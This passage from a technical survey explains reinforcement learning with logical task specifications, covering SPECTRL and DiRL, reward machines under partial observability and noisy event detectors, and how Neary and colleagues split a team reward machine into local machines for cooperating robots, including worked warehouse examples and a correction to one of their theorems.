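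The last result is good evidence for partial credit, since only the reward changed. The comparison with the other two methods is harder to interpret. Their policies received only the robot's current state, which did not include the points it had already visited. SPECTRL's policies also received the monitor state and used a separate neural network for each monitor state. The experiment does not show how TLTL's reward would have performed with the same memory.

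SPECTRL also learned to move a cart to the right and back while balancing a pole on it. TLTL learned this more slowly, and the constrained cross-entropy method failed.

### The language outlasts the monitor

Two years later, most of the same researchers kept the language but dropped the monitor. In *Compositional Reinforcement Learning from Logical Specifications*, Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2021) compile a specification into an abstract graph whose vertices are regions to reach and whose edges are short subtasks. Their algorithm, DiRL, trains a separate policy for each edge it needs and estimates how often that policy succeeds. It then chooses a route with Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, using −log(success probability) as the length of each edge. A route made of two edges with success rates of 0.9 and 0.8 succeeds at least 72 per cent of the time.

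In tests on five increasingly long tasks in a 16-room building, averaged over ten runs, DiRL learned all five tasks, while SPECTRL, two reward machine methods and the other baselines got no further than the second. The paper attributes SPECTRL's failure to training on the whole task at once, without planning a route. The number of steps DiRL needed grew roughly in line with the size of the graph. However, DiRL assumes that training can restart from any state the robot has already visited, which is easy in a simulator but not with a real robot in a warehouse.

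Later work has mostly followed this route. *Inductive Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Specifications* (2024) and *Generalization of Compositional Tasks with Logical Specification via Implicit Planning* (2024) both write tasks in SPECTRL and learn them through an abstract graph. *Logical Specifications-guided Dynamic Task Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) does the same and also tries to reduce the number of training steps spent on subtasks.

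*Automating the Refinement of Reinforcement Learning Specifications* (Ambadkar, Žikelić and Verma, 2025) presents AutoSpec, a tool for refining specifications that are correct but too coarse to learn from. If a goal region includes a room with no way out, for example, AutoSpec shrinks the region to the part that successful attempts reached. In that test, success rose from 15 to 85 per cent. In randomly generated buildings with 100 rooms, adding AutoSpec to DiRL raised success from about 20 to about 60 per cent over five runs. Any trajectory that satisfies the refined specification provably also satisfies the original. But AutoSpec needs some successful attempts to learn from, so it could not help a base algorithm that produced none on several subtasks.

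### Differences from a reward machine

A reward machine records which stage the task has reached, while registers also record how well the earlier stages went. Because registers hold real numbers, there are infinitely many augmented states. QRM's tables and convergence proof therefore do not apply, and Jothimurugan and colleagues give no convergence theorem of their own. A register could in principle hold an unlimited count, which a reward machine cannot, but SPECTRL's compiler uses registers only to record degrees of success.

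Graded predicates distinguish SPECTRL from reward machines less than they seem to. Events in a reward machine either occur or do not, but the general reward machines of Toro Icarte and colleagues can output a reward that depends on the robot's position, including its distance from a goal. SPECTRL derives such a reward from the guards, while the designer of a reward machine has to write it by hand, as Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues did for the reward machines in their comparison.

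The third difference is that a task monitor may have several transitions open at once, and the policy picks one, whereas in a reward machine the current state and the events determine the next state. A monitor can have registers and graded predicates without giving the policy this choice. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) compiles a graded version of LTLf, with truth values from 0 to 1, into monitors that have registers but leave the policy no choice of transition. Unlike SPECTRL's augmented state, the paper's formal definition of the combined state omits the register values, even though the reward depends on them.

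### One robot's choice, three robots' disagreement

Choosing transitions is mostly harmless for a single robot because the same policy controls the choice and the movement, and the same score trains both. If the task is "reach P or reach Q", the robot can pick either and then go there.

Eappen and Jagannathan show how this can fail when every robot has its own copy of the monitor. In one example, the task is "each robot reaches P on its own, or all robots reach Q together". If robot 1 chooses Q while robots 2 and 3 choose P, each choice is permitted, but the team fails because robot 1 waits at Q for the other two, which never come.

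The conflict can begin well before the robots have to meet. In another of their examples, each robot either visits P alone and then meets the others at Q, or visits P′ alone and then meets them at Q′. Choosing between P and P′ therefore commits a robot to a meeting point. If the robots chose independently and at random, three would all agree a quarter of the time, and ten would agree on average once in 512 attempts.

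Robots can also disagree about timing, even if the task has only one branch. Suppose all three are at the inspection point, and two of them count the inspection as done and drive off. The third waits one more step to try for a higher score. By then the others have left, so its guard is false and its copy of the monitor stays in "under way".

Copies of a reward machine that start in the same state cannot separate in this way, because they make the same transitions unless the robots receive different events.

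## Three ways an agent can lose track of the task

An agent with a partial view can lose track of a task in three ways. It may read every event correctly but be unable to see something it needs to know to choose its next move, such as what is in the next room. Its detector may report a parcel that is not there. Or an event may happen to a teammate at the other end of the building, where the agent has no detector. The term "partial observability" covers all three problems, but they need different remedies.

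### A machine that remembers what is out of sight

*Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that reads events correctly but sees only the room it is in. In the paper's cookie domain, a hallway connects an orange, a green and a blue room. When the agent presses a button in the orange room, a cookie appears at random in the green or the blue room. The agent earns a reward of 1 for eating the cookie and can then press the button again. The hallway looks the same wherever the cookie is, but the agent's best move there depends on the cookie's location.

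A machine with a single state that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent eats a cookie describes this reward exactly, but it is useless as a memory. A machine with four states can give the same rewards and also record whether there is no cookie, a cookie in one of the two rooms, a cookie in the green room, or a cookie in the blue room. If the agent looks into the blue room and finds nothing, this machine moves to "cookie in green". The policy can then choose the correct turn in the hallway using only the current view and the machine state.

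Toro Icarte and colleagues call a machine perfect for an environment if its state replaces the whole history when it comes to predicting what happens next. With o for an observation, a for an action, r for a reward and u for the machine state, the condition is

Pr(o_{t+1}, r_t | o₀, a₀, …, o_t, a_t) = Pr(o_{t+1}, r_t | o_t, u_t, a_t)

for every history that any policy can produce. If a machine is perfect, an optimal policy on the pairs (o, u) is also optimal for the original problem.

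A perfect machine exists whenever the agent can reach only finitely many belief states. A belief state is the probability of each environment state, given everything the agent has observed and done. In the proof, the machine has one state for each belief state and a separate event for every combination of action and observation. If a designer supplies only a few events, there may therefore be no perfect machine that uses only those events, even when the agent can reach only finitely many belief states.

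### Searching for the machine

Checking the condition directly would mean predicting raw observations, which may be images. Toro Icarte and colleagues instead ask how well a machine narrows down the next set of events. The designer supplies the events, the labelling function and a maximum number of machine states. The agent then acts at random and records what it reads. For a candidate machine, let N(u, σ) contain every set of events that ever came straight after the set σ while the machine was in state u. The search looks for the machine that minimises

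Σ log |N(u_t, σ_t)|,

where the sum covers all time steps of all recorded attempts, and |N| is the number of items in N.

After a step in the hallway of the cookie domain, the next reading can be the hallway again, the orange room, or the green or blue room with or without a cookie. A machine with one state has to allow all six readings, so the penalty for the step is log 6, about 1.79. When the four-state machine is in the state "cookie in green", a green room without a cookie and a blue room with one are both impossible. Four readings remain, and the penalty falls to log 4, about 1.39.

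With unlimited data from a policy that keeps trying every action, any perfect machine within the size limit provably minimises this sum. But a machine that minimises the sum is not always perfect. Toro Icarte and colleagues give a counterexample in which an invisible force usually drags the agent down when it tries to move up, and a button turns the force on or off. A perfect machine needs two states, one for each setting. However, the button changes only how likely the outcomes are, not which outcomes are possible. The sets N therefore stay the same size, and adding the second state does not lower the sum.

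The number of possible machines is enormous. On 120 test problems, a simple local search was the most successful of four search methods, finding the best result, alone or tied, on 85. It starts from a random machine, repeatedly makes the single transition change that most improves the objective, and restarts from another random machine when no change helps. Constraint programming, an exact method, found the best result, alone or tied, on 60 problems and was strongest on the smallest data sets.

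The agent then learns a policy on the pairs (o, u). If it later reads something that is not in N, it adds the new attempt to its data and searches for a machine again. If the search finds one with a lower objective value, that machine replaces the old one, and the agent has to relearn its policy from scratch.

One version of the method learns the policy with QRM, whose extra updates for other machine states rely on the agent's movement not depending on the machine state. That condition fails here because an agent cannot find a cookie in the green room while the machine is correctly in "cookie in blue", so such a step should not change the table for that state. The modified QRM shares a step with another machine state only if the new reading is in N for that state. This removes only some of the bias. In the example with the invisible force, steps taken with the force on would still change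 the table for the force being off.

Toro Icarte and colleagues tested the method on the cookie domain and on two others with the same layout of three rooms and a hallway. In the symbol domain, a sign in the orange room shows which symbol the agent must visit, and sometimes in which room. In the 2-keys domain, the agent must open two doors with two different keys. The keys lie in random rooms, and the agent can carry only one at a time. They compared the method with a deep Q-learning agent that received its last ten observations and with three agents that used recurrent neural networks, which carry a learned memory from one step to the next. All four comparison agents also received the events.

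The learned machines led to an optimal policy in the cookie domain and a nearly optimal one in the symbol domain. In the 2-keys domain, they did considerably better with QRM than with ordinary deep Q-learning. None of the comparison methods made much progress in any domain, even though the published curves show the best of 5 or 30 runs for each of them and the median of 30 runs for the learned machines. But all three domains are small, and a few well-chosen events capture nearly everything worth remembering in them.

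### Learning from rewards or from behaviour

Most other methods for learning a reward machine from one agent's experience assume that the agent sees the full environment state. They search for the smallest machine that reproduces the observed rewards. In the cookie domain, they would return the machine with one state.

*Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2025) shows how to learn a reward machine from an agent's behaviour without observing its rewards. Suppose a warehouse robot in a particular cell turns towards its shelf after one sequence of events and towards the inspection point after another. The robot's policy depends only on the cell and the machine state, so the two sequences must have led to different machine states. The method collects such pairs and uses a constraint solver to find the smallest machine in which the two sequences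 in every pair lead to different states. With sequences up to a certain finite length, this machine is provably equivalent to the true one, as far as behaviour in that environment can reveal it.

The observer needs to know how the environment works, which events are true where (the labelling function), and an upper limit on the number of machine states. "Partially observed" in the title refers to this observer, who sees neither the rewards nor the machine state, while the robot can access its machine state. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) also treats the labelling function as unknown. Learning reward machines in a team is also harder because no single agent records all the events.

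### When the detector makes mistakes

A detector's mistakes matter most for rare events. Suppose a detector for robot 1's shelf is right 99 per cent of the time, both when the robot is at the shelf and when it is not. The shelf is one of 100 cells, and before the reading all cells are equally likely. If the detector fires, the probability that the robot is really at the shelf is

(0.99 × 0.01) / (0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99) = 0.5.

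A true alarm and a false one are equally likely, so the robot's uncertainty about the event carries over to the machine state, and it should consider "empty" and "loaded" equally likely to be the correct state.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, prove that this problem is equivalent to a partially observable decision process in which the machine state is part of what is hidden. They compare three ways of estimating it. The simplest is to pick the likeliest events at each step and move the machine as if they were certain. Another is to keep a belief, meaning a probability for each machine state, and update it with each new reading as if the readings were independent. In symbols, with M_t(σ) for the probability that the detector gives to the set of events σ at step t,

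b_t(u) = Σ b_{t−1}(u′) × M_t(σ),

where the sum covers all pairs of u′ and σ for which σ moves the machine from u′ to u. The last method trains a model to predict the machine state directly from the whole history.

### Ten looks at the same blurred image

Suppose robot 1 stands still at its shelf with a smudged camera. From the image, its detector gives a probability of 0.1 that the robot has collected the parcel. The robot looks again at every step, and the image does not change. For a machine with the states "empty" and "loaded", the independent update becomes

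b_t(loaded) = b_{t−1}(loaded) + 0.1 × b_{t−1}(empty).

The belief in "loaded" is 0.1 after one look and 0.19 after two. It passes one half at the seventh look and reaches 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65, after ten. The correct probability is still 0.1, because nothing has happened between looks and all ten readings share one cause, so they are either all right or all wrong. The formula would be right for ten separate attempts to grab a parcel, each with an independent 0.1 chance of success.

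Acting on the most likely event does better here, since it keeps the machine in "empty", which is right nine times out of ten. With a reading of 0.6, however, it would move the machine to "loaded" at once. No transition leads back from "loaded" to "empty", so even a perfectly clear later image could not correct a mistake. A model trained on whole histories could learn that a second look at the same image adds no information, and leave the probability at 0.1 or 0.6.

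Li and colleagues call a method consistent if, given an ideal model, it would recover the exact probability of each machine state after every history. All three methods are consistent when the agent sees the full environment state, but only prediction from the whole history is consistent when it does not. Better detectors would not fix the independent update, because in the smudged camera example the reading of 0.1 may be exactly right for a single image and the total would still be wrong.

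The same failures appeared in Li and colleagues' experiments. In a small gold mine, an agent has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from worthless iron pyrite. The agent that acted on the most likely event often dug at a nearby cell that it rated 60 per cent likely to hold gold, dug up pyrite, and went straight to the depot. The agent with the independent update dug at one cell again and again, which raised its belief that it had gold. The third method dug at several different cells. For this domain, Li and colleagues implemented this method by updating the belief only the first time the agent digs at its current cell.

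In a driving task, the car's camera faces forwards, so the agent cannot see the traffic light when reversing into the junction. The agent that acted on the most likely event often reversed through red lights. In a cleaning task, the agent with the independent update often stayed in the foyer and never entered the kitchen, while it grew more confident that the chores were already done. Across these three domains and a robot-car task, over eight runs each, the agent that predicted from the whole history performed almost as well as one that received the true events. An agent with a general-purpose memory and no access to the machine's structure made little progress.

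The best method is also the most demanding because its training data must pair each history with the true machine state. Li and colleagues collected 2,000 labelled episodes for each of the three larger domains. The method also needs a new predictor for each new task, since the machine changes, whereas a detector for "parcel collected" works in any task that uses this event. All the methods received the true rewards during training.

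### Later methods still add up repeated errors

*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) presents Prob-IRM, which learns the reward machine itself from unreliable readings. For each recorded attempt, it uses the detectors' probabilities to draw ten plausible versions of what happened. A logic-based learner, which may ignore unlikely versions, then looks for a simple machine that fits most of them. The method assumes that the agent knows for certain when an attempt has ended and whether it succeeded.

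In a simulated office where only the detectors for the first events of each task were noisy, Prob-IRM performed as well as a correct handwritten machine on two tasks. On a third, which required visits to four places in order, it did worse than the handwritten machine when detections were 80 per cent reliable. An earlier learner that treated every reading as correct did well without noise and much worse with it. At 80 per cent reliability, performance was high for sequences of up to three places, fell slightly at four and fell sharply at five. If each of five readings is correct with probability 0.8, all five are correct about a third of the time, so the learner gets few examples without errors.

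Prob-IRM tracks the machine state with the independent update. When Parac and colleagues added noise to all the relevant detectors, the handwritten machine was correct but did worse than the learned one. At every step, a little probability leaked from the handwritten machine's initial state to its final state, and the learned machine leaked more slowly. An attempt stopped once the belief in the final states reached one half, so some attempts could end before the agent had done anything.

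*RM-VLM* (Parac, Ardon and colleagues, 2026) uses a large language model to write the machine from a task description and a vision-language model to detect events in images. The paper reports higher success rates in three domains than earlier methods that took rewards from such models. Its belief update also uses the detector's measured error rates and an estimate of which events are plausible in each machine state. For example, if an agent has to unlock a drawer before opening it, a false report that the drawer is open cannot complete the task while the machine is still in the "locked" state.

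This makes single errors less harmful, but the update still treats each time step as fresh evidence. Suppose a robot collects its parcel at any given step with probability 0.01. Its detector reports 90 per cent of true collections and raises a false alarm in 10 per cent of other steps. After one report, this update gives "loaded" a probability of 0.08. If a smudge on the lens causes the same false report ten times in a row, the probability rises to 0.58.

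### Why robot 1 can't know whether robot 2 has collected

In the warehouse, robot 1 reads c1 without error but does not see robot 2. Suppose robot 1 makes the same moves in two attempts. Robot 2 reaches its shelf at step 8 in the first attempt, but in the second its wheels slip so often that it is still on its way at step 12. The robots move independently and robot 1 receives no messages, so everything robot 1 observes and does up to step 12 can be identical in both attempts.

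Robot 1 can compute what it remembers only from that history, so its memory would be the same in both attempts whether it used a machine with three states, a machine with a thousand states, a recurrent network or a complete log. Any definite answer to the question "has robot 2 collected its parcel?" is therefore wrong in one of the attempts. More accurate detectors would not help, because robot 1's detectors made no mistakes.

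The argument depends on robot 2 having no effect on what robot 1 sees. If collecting parcel 2 opened a gate in robot 1's aisle, robot 1 could see the open gate and remember it. Memory would then be enough, as it is in the cookie domain.

Robot 1 can instead make an assumption about its teammate. Suppose it knows that robot 2 always heads straight for a shelf 8 steps away, and that each attempted step succeeds with probability 0.8. The probability that robot 2 has arrived is 0.17 after 8 time steps, 0.93 after 12 and more than 0.99 after 15. Robot 1 can therefore wait until step 15 and be almost certain that robot 2 has arrived, without receiving a message. But its record then has to include a clock, and because its confidence depends only on the time elapsed, it becomes just as confident when robot 2's battery is flat. The probabilities also change while the robots are still learning, because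 robot 2's policy keeps changing.

Alternatively, robot 1 can receive a single message when robot 2 collects its parcel, and it then knows for the rest of the task that the parcel has been collected. The messages robot 1 needs depend on its local event set, the events it observes or is told of.

### A remedy for one problem can fail on another

Suppose the agent in the cookie domain has the perfect four-state machine, but its detector once reports a cookie in the green room when the room is empty. The machine records this false event as it would a true one and moves to "cookie in green", so the agent may keep searching the green room while the cookie is in the blue room.

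Accurate tracking does not make up for a machine that records too little. The cookie domain's one-state machine has only one possible state, so any method can identify the current state with certainty, however noisy the detector. But a policy that receives only this state and the current view lacks the information to choose which way to turn in the hallway.

Prediction from the whole history is the only method that is consistent in general, but it too is limited when an agent has teammates. A predictor trained on robot 1's histories would learn to give a probability of 0.93 at step 12 that robot 2 has its parcel. This figure is right over many attempts, and robot 1 cannot get a better one. But it is the same whether or not robot 2 has arrived.

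Messages do not correct misreadings. If robot 2's detector reports a parcel that is not there, a perfect radio link still passes the error on, and all three robots move their machines to the same wrong state. Repeating the report adds no evidence, and voting doesn't help if every vote relies on that one reading. Even a correct message is useful only if robot 1 can store it. If robot 1 receives a message at step 8 that robot 2 has its parcel, but robot 1's machine has no state to record this, the information is lost by step 9.

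## Splitting one team machine into a machine for each agent

Before the warehouse robots can send each other useful messages, someone has to decide which events each robot hears about and what its machine records. In the method of Neary and colleagues, a designer writes one reward machine for the whole task and lists the events each agent hears about. An algorithm then reduces the team machine to a small local machine for each agent, and a second algorithm checks whether the local machines together still describe the original task.

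### Merging stages that an agent can't tell apart

The list for agent i is called its local event set, Σ_i. Every event in the task must belong to at least one of these sets. In the warehouse, robot 1 has {c1, m}, robot 2 has {c2, m} and robot 3 has {c3, m}. The inspection m is a shared event because it belongs to more than one set, while each collection is private to one robot.

The local machine for agent i is the projection of the team machine onto Σ_i. Computing it takes two steps:

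1. If an event outside Σ_i leads from one state to another, merge the two states.
2. If an event in Σ_i leads from two merged states to two different states, merge those two as well. Repeat until every event leads from each group of merged states to a single group.

Each group becomes one state of the local machine. The group that contains the team's initial state is the new initial state, and a group is final if it contains at least one of the team's final states. The local machine gives a reward of 1 when it enters a final group.

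Robot 1's local event set does not include c2 and c3. Merging the states that these events connect puts the four states without parcel 1 into one group and the four states with parcel 1 into another, while "inspected" stays on its own. Event c1 leads from the first group to the second, and m leads from the second group to "inspected". This gives the familiar machine with the states "empty", "loaded" and "inspected". Robots 2 and 3 get the same machine with c2 or c3 in place of c1, so the nine-state team machine is split into three machines with three states each.

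The second step changed nothing in this example, but it would if the team machine were drawn slightly differently. When the robots meet at the inspection point too early, the team machine stays in its current state. Neary and colleagues represent this by leaving the transition function δ undefined, so those states have no arrow for m. Suppose the designer instead draws an arrow for m from each of those states back to itself. The group "loaded" then contains states where m loops and one state where m leads to "inspected", so the second step has to merge "loaded" with "inspected". Robot 1's machine would then give its reward as soon as the robot collected its parcel, and none of the three local machines would include the inspection.

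### Putting the pieces back together

To check whether a split has lost anything, the designer combines the local machines into a single machine, called their parallel composition. Each of its states consists of one state from each local machine. An event moves every local machine that has it in its event set and leaves the others in their current states. If any machine with the event in its set has no transition for it in its current state, the composition has none either. The composition is in a final state when every local machine is.

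Three machines with three states each have 27 combinations of states. From (empty, empty, empty), the private events c1, c2 and c3 lead to the eight combinations of "empty" and "loaded". Event m has a transition only from (loaded, loaded, loaded), and it moves all three machines to "inspected" at once, which adds a ninth reachable combination. The other 18, such as (inspected, empty, loaded), never occur.

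The remaining question is whether these nine states behave like the nine of the team machine. Two machines over the same events are bisimilar if there is a way to pair their states such that

- the two initial states form a pair,
- in every pair, either both states are final or neither is, and
- in every pair, whenever one state has a transition for an event, so does the other, and the two next states also form a pair.

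In the warehouse example, the team machine's state "parcels 1 and 3" pairs with the agents' states (loaded, empty, loaded). From both, only c2 causes a transition, and the resulting states are also a pair. The other states pair up in the same way, so the split passes the test.

This check takes time proportional to |Σ|(|U| + |U_p|), where U_p is the set of states of the composition. For ten robots, the team machine has 1,025 states and the composition has 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations, of which 1,025 are reachable. The designer therefore still has to build the team machine once, but no robot has to store it or learn with it.

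If the test fails, Neary and colleagues suggest adding events to the local sets and trying again. This always works in the end, because an agent with every event in its set has the team machine as its local machine. But each robot would then have 900 augmented states instead of 300 and would need to hear about every parcel. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (2026) proves that a restricted class of machines, in which each event labels exactly one transition, always splits into three-state machines, one per event.

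### The buttons task

The three warehouse robots have nearly identical jobs, but the three agents in Neary and colleagues' main example have different ones. Agent 1 has to reach a goal. Coloured regions block the agents' paths until someone presses the button of the same colour. Agent 1 presses the yellow button, which lets agent 2 through to the green button. Agent 2 presses the green button, which lets agent 3 through. Agents 2 and 3 then have to stand on the red button together to clear agent 1's path to the goal.

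The team machine has eight states: the start, yellow pressed, green pressed, agent 2 on the red button, agent 3 on the red button, both on it, red pressed, and goal reached. Stepping off the red button before it activates takes the machine back a stage. Neary and colleagues project it onto these event sets:

| Agent | Local event set | States of the local machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | yellow, red, goal | start, yellow pressed, red pressed, goal reached |
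| 2 | yellow, green, own steps on and off the red button, red | start, yellow pressed, green pressed, standing on red, red pressed |
| 3 | green, own steps on and off the red button, red | start, green pressed, standing on red, red pressed |

Agent 1's machine has a single state for everything between the yellow and the red button, because it makes no difference to agent 1 which teammate reaches the red button first. The composition has 4 × 5 × 4 = 80 combinations of states, but only eight can be reached from the start, one for each state of the team machine.

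The local machines have 13 states in total, five more than the team machine, but each agent's table covers only its own positions and actions instead of every combination across the team. On a grid of 100 cells with five actions, the three agents' tables have 100 × 5 × 13 = 6,500 entries in total. Neary and colleagues estimate that a central policy for the three agents would need about two billion.

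### When the team has finished, and when one agent has

For a sequence of events ξ, let P_i(ξ) be what remains after deleting every event outside Σ_i. From the sequence c2, c1, c3, m, robot 1 reads c1, m. Write R(ξ) = 1 if the sequence completes the team machine and 0 if not, and likewise R_i for the local machines. The first theorem in the paper states that if the team machine is bisimilar to the parallel composition of its projections, then for every ξ

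R(ξ) = 1 if and only if R_i(P_i(ξ)) = 1 for every agent i.

The proof is that bisimilar machines reach their final states on the same sequences, and the composition is by definition in a final state exactly when all the local machines are.

The theorem as printed also has an "Otherwise" clause, which gives the team machine and every local machine the value 0. The buttons task shows that this clause is false. Once agents 2 and 3 have pressed the red button, agent 3's machine is in its final state, because the goal event is not in that agent's event set and the projection has merged "red pressed" with "goal reached". Agent 1 has not yet reached the goal, so the team machine is still incomplete. The correct statement is that when the team task is incomplete, at least one local machine is incomplete.

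The proof supports only this weaker statement. Corazza and colleagues restate the theorem without the extra clause, and their proof of a more general version shows only that some local machine is incomplete. The original paper's second theorem ends with the same clause and needs the same correction, but its bounds on the team's chance of success rely only on the "if and only if" part. A designer who believed the clause might let agent 3 announce that the whole task was finished.

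### Every agent concerned has to agree

On the warehouse floor, each robot has to work out the events from its own cell and its own machine state, instead of reading them from a list as the machines have so far. It does this with a local labelling function L_i(s_i, uⁱ). Robot 1 can work out c1 this way but not m, which depends on all three robots. Neary and colleagues therefore let L_i return every event that could be happening as far as agent i can tell. It returns m for a loaded robot at the inspection point, but not for an empty robot or one in an aisle.

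Before an agent moves its machine on a shared event, it checks with all the agents that have the event in their sets. If all of their labelling functions returned the event at that step, their machines move together; otherwise, none of them moves on that event.

The same rule covers both meetings and announcements. At the inspection point, each robot's vote depends on where it stands. For the yellow button, agent 2 always votes "yes" while its machine is at the start, because it cannot tell whether agent 1 is pressing the button. Agent 1's position alone then decides the outcome, so the vote amounts to a message from agent 1. An agent that followed the rule strictly would ask its teammates at every step while its own vote was "yes". In a case like this, it needs less communication if agent 2 waits for agent 1 to send a message.

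Votes should depend on the machine state as well as position. Suppose robot 2 has to collect a part and hand it to robot 1 at a bench, and robot 1 then has to deliver it. The robots pass the bench together before robot 2 has the part. If both vote on position alone, robot 1's machine records a handover, and robot 1 makes an empty delivery to the customer, which completes its machine. If robot 2 later collects the part and meets robot 1 at the bench again, robot 2's machine is complete too. But the team machine did not change state at the first meeting, so it still requires a delivery. Robot 2 prevents this by voting "no" until its machine is in "part collected". The formal definitions allow position-only votes, but the proofs assume that the team machine has a transition for every event the labelling function reports.

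### Removing the premises one at a time

The second theorem extends the "if and only if" result from event sequences to the agents' actual movements. It has four premises, each of which rules out a different kind of failure: the team machine is bisimilar to the composition of the agents' machines, the team labelling function splits into local ones, each agent has at most one event per step, and the agents agree on shared events.

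Bisimilarity can fail when the order of events matters. Suppose robot 1 must collect its parcel (c1) before robot 2 collects its own (c2), and the two must then meet for inspection (m). If the local event sets are {c1, m} and {c2, m}, robot 2's machine does not track c1. The sequence c2, c1, m then completes both local machines but not the team machine, which does not advance on the early c2 and still requires a c2 after c1. Adding c1 to robot 2's set repairs the split but requires one message.

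Bisimilarity alone is not enough, as an example from Neary and colleagues shows. They point out that if the yellow button were missing from agent 1's event set, agent 1's machine would no longer require it to press the button. The split would still pass the bisimilarity test, because agent 2's machine also contains the yellow event and cannot advance without it, so the composition has the same eight reachable states. But the labelling function would fail. With yellow only in agent 2's set, agent 2 would have to tell from its own cell whether agent 1 is on the button, and it can't. In general, whenever an event is not happening, at least one of the agents that share it must be able to rule it out from its own cell and machine state.

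This requirement also excludes some meetings. The event "robots 1 and 2 are both at the inspection point" can be split into two votes, because a robot that is elsewhere votes "no". But "robots 1 and 2 are in the same cell" can't be split, because whichever cell robot 1 is in, robot 2 might be there too, so both would always vote "yes". A designer can get around this by defining 100 events, one for a meeting in each cell.

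Limiting each agent to one event per step prevents conflicts over the order in which machines read events. If robots 1 and 2 collect their parcels in the same step, the team machine can read c1 and c2 in either order and end up in the same state. But suppose robot 1's shelf is at the inspection point, where the other two robots are already waiting with their parcels, and robot 1 reports c1 and m together. The team machine may read c1 first, then m, and complete the task, while robot 1's machine reads m first, which has no effect, then reads c1 and stops at "loaded" without finishing. If robot 1 votes for m only once its machine is in "loaded", it reports c1 at one step and m at the next. This takes one extra step but removes the conflict.

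Without agreement on shared events, each robot would move to "inspected" when it reached the inspection point with its parcel, whether or not the others were there. All 27 combinations would become reachable. Three robots that came and went at different times would all finish their local machines without the joint inspection taking place. The premise also assumes that every vote arrives. A later section covers lost messages.

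Training the agents separately also requires the assumption that they move independently, which the first two theorems do not use. Two robots that have each learned alone to drive straight through a narrow aisle would block each other, even though their machines are correct.

Taken literally, this assumption would also exclude the buttons task, because agent 2 can enter the yellow region only after agent 1 has pressed the yellow button. Corazza and colleagues relax it so that an agent's movement may also depend on the state of its own local machine. This covers the buttons task, since agent 2's machine records the yellow button. But movement next to a coloured region then depends on the machine state, which makes QRM's extra updates unreliable there.

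### How likely is the team to succeed?

Even if the split is perfect, the agents' policies may still be imperfect. Let V be the probability that the team completes its task when all agents follow their policies, and let V_i be the probability that agent i's local machine reaches a final state in those same attempts. Since each machine gives a reward of 1 at most once, these probabilities equal the expected undiscounted rewards.

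The team succeeds exactly when all the local machines finish, so V cannot be higher than the smallest V_i. For the lower bound, agent i's machine fails to finish with probability 1 − V_i. The probability that at least one of them fails is no more than the sum of these numbers, (1 − V₁) + … + (1 − V_N). Subtracting this sum from 1 gives

max{0, V₁ + … + V_N − (N − 1)} ≤ V ≤ min{V₁, …, V_N}.

If three agents each have a success rate of 0.9, the lower bound on the team's success rate is 2.7 − 2 = 0.7 and the upper bound is 0.9. With ten such agents, the lower bound is 9 − 9 = 0, so the theorem no longer guarantees any success. The team could fail every time if each agent failed in a different tenth of the attempts. If the agents' failures were independent, the team's success rate would be 0.73 with three agents and 0.35 with ten. To guarantee a team of ten a success rate of 0.9, every agent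 needs a rate of 0.99.

The lower bound matters when agents finish separately, for instance if they meet and then go to ten different places. In the warehouse, all three local machines finish on the same event m, so V, V₁, V₂ and V₃ are equal and the upper bound is exact. It is also exact in the buttons task, because agent 1 can reach the goal only after the red button has completed the other two machines.

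The V_i in these bounds are success probabilities for attempts in which the whole team acts together, so success rates from solo training can't replace them. Robot 1 may finish 99 per cent of its solo attempts, but if robot 2's battery is flat, m never occurs and V₁ is 0. Discounted values can't be used in the bounds either. With γ = 0.9, a robot that always finishes after exactly 20 further steps has a success probability of 1 but a discounted value of about 0.12.

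### Training alone with simulated teammates

The learning method, decentralised Q-learning with projected reward machines (DQPRM), trains each agent alone in the environment. The agent learns one Q-table for each state of its local machine, as in QRM. Its machine reads private events as usual. When the agent's labelling function returns a shared event, no teammates are present to confirm it, so the algorithm accepts the event with a fixed probability, which Neary and colleagues set to 0.3.

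A loaded robot that waits at the inspection point therefore gets its inspection after 3.3 steps on average. With γ = 0.9, the value W of waiting there satisfies

W = 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.9 × W,

which gives W ≈ 0.81. Leaving only postpones the reward, so the robot learns to drive to the inspection point and stay there. On the real floor, the wait may be 30 steps instead of three. The robot still behaves correctly, because its policy depends only on its cell and machine state and not on how long it has been waiting.

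Neary and colleagues call this approach optimistic because the simulated teammates always do their part eventually. But it keeps each agent's learning problem the same throughout training. When agents learn together, their teammates' behaviour keeps changing, and an agent that has learned to wait at the inspection point may find that the others have not learned to come. An agent that trains alone also earns its reward more often, because the reward does not depend on two or nine untrained agents succeeding in the same attempt.

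### The experiments of 2021

The original experiments, now mainly of historical interest, used tables, not neural networks, on a grid of 10 by 10 cells. An agent could move in four directions or stay put, and each move had a 2 per cent chance of ending in an adjacent cell instead. Attempts lasted up to 1,000 steps. Besides the buttons task, there were two rendezvous tasks, one with two agents and one with ten, in which the agents had to meet in one cell and then go to separate goals. Neary and colleagues ran each method ten times per task and plotted the median number of steps the team needed to finish as training went on.

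DQPRM was compared with three other methods. One was a central learner that used QRM on the whole team's positions and actions. In the other two, the agents learned side by side, either with ordinary Q-learning or with a hierarchy of subtasks such as "go to the yellow button". The agents in both had a memory of the task's progress, so any failures were not simply due to forgetting which buttons had been pressed.

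With two agents, DQPRM learned more than ten times faster than the central learner, and the hierarchical agents did slightly better than DQPRM. With ten agents, DQPRM quickly found a policy that completed the task, while neither group of side-by-side learners did so within the allowed training time. In the buttons task, DQPRM's team finished 20 steps sooner than the hierarchical one. Neary and colleagues think the hierarchy's fixed set of subtasks excluded the best routes. They tested the central learner only with two agents because of the memory it would need for three.

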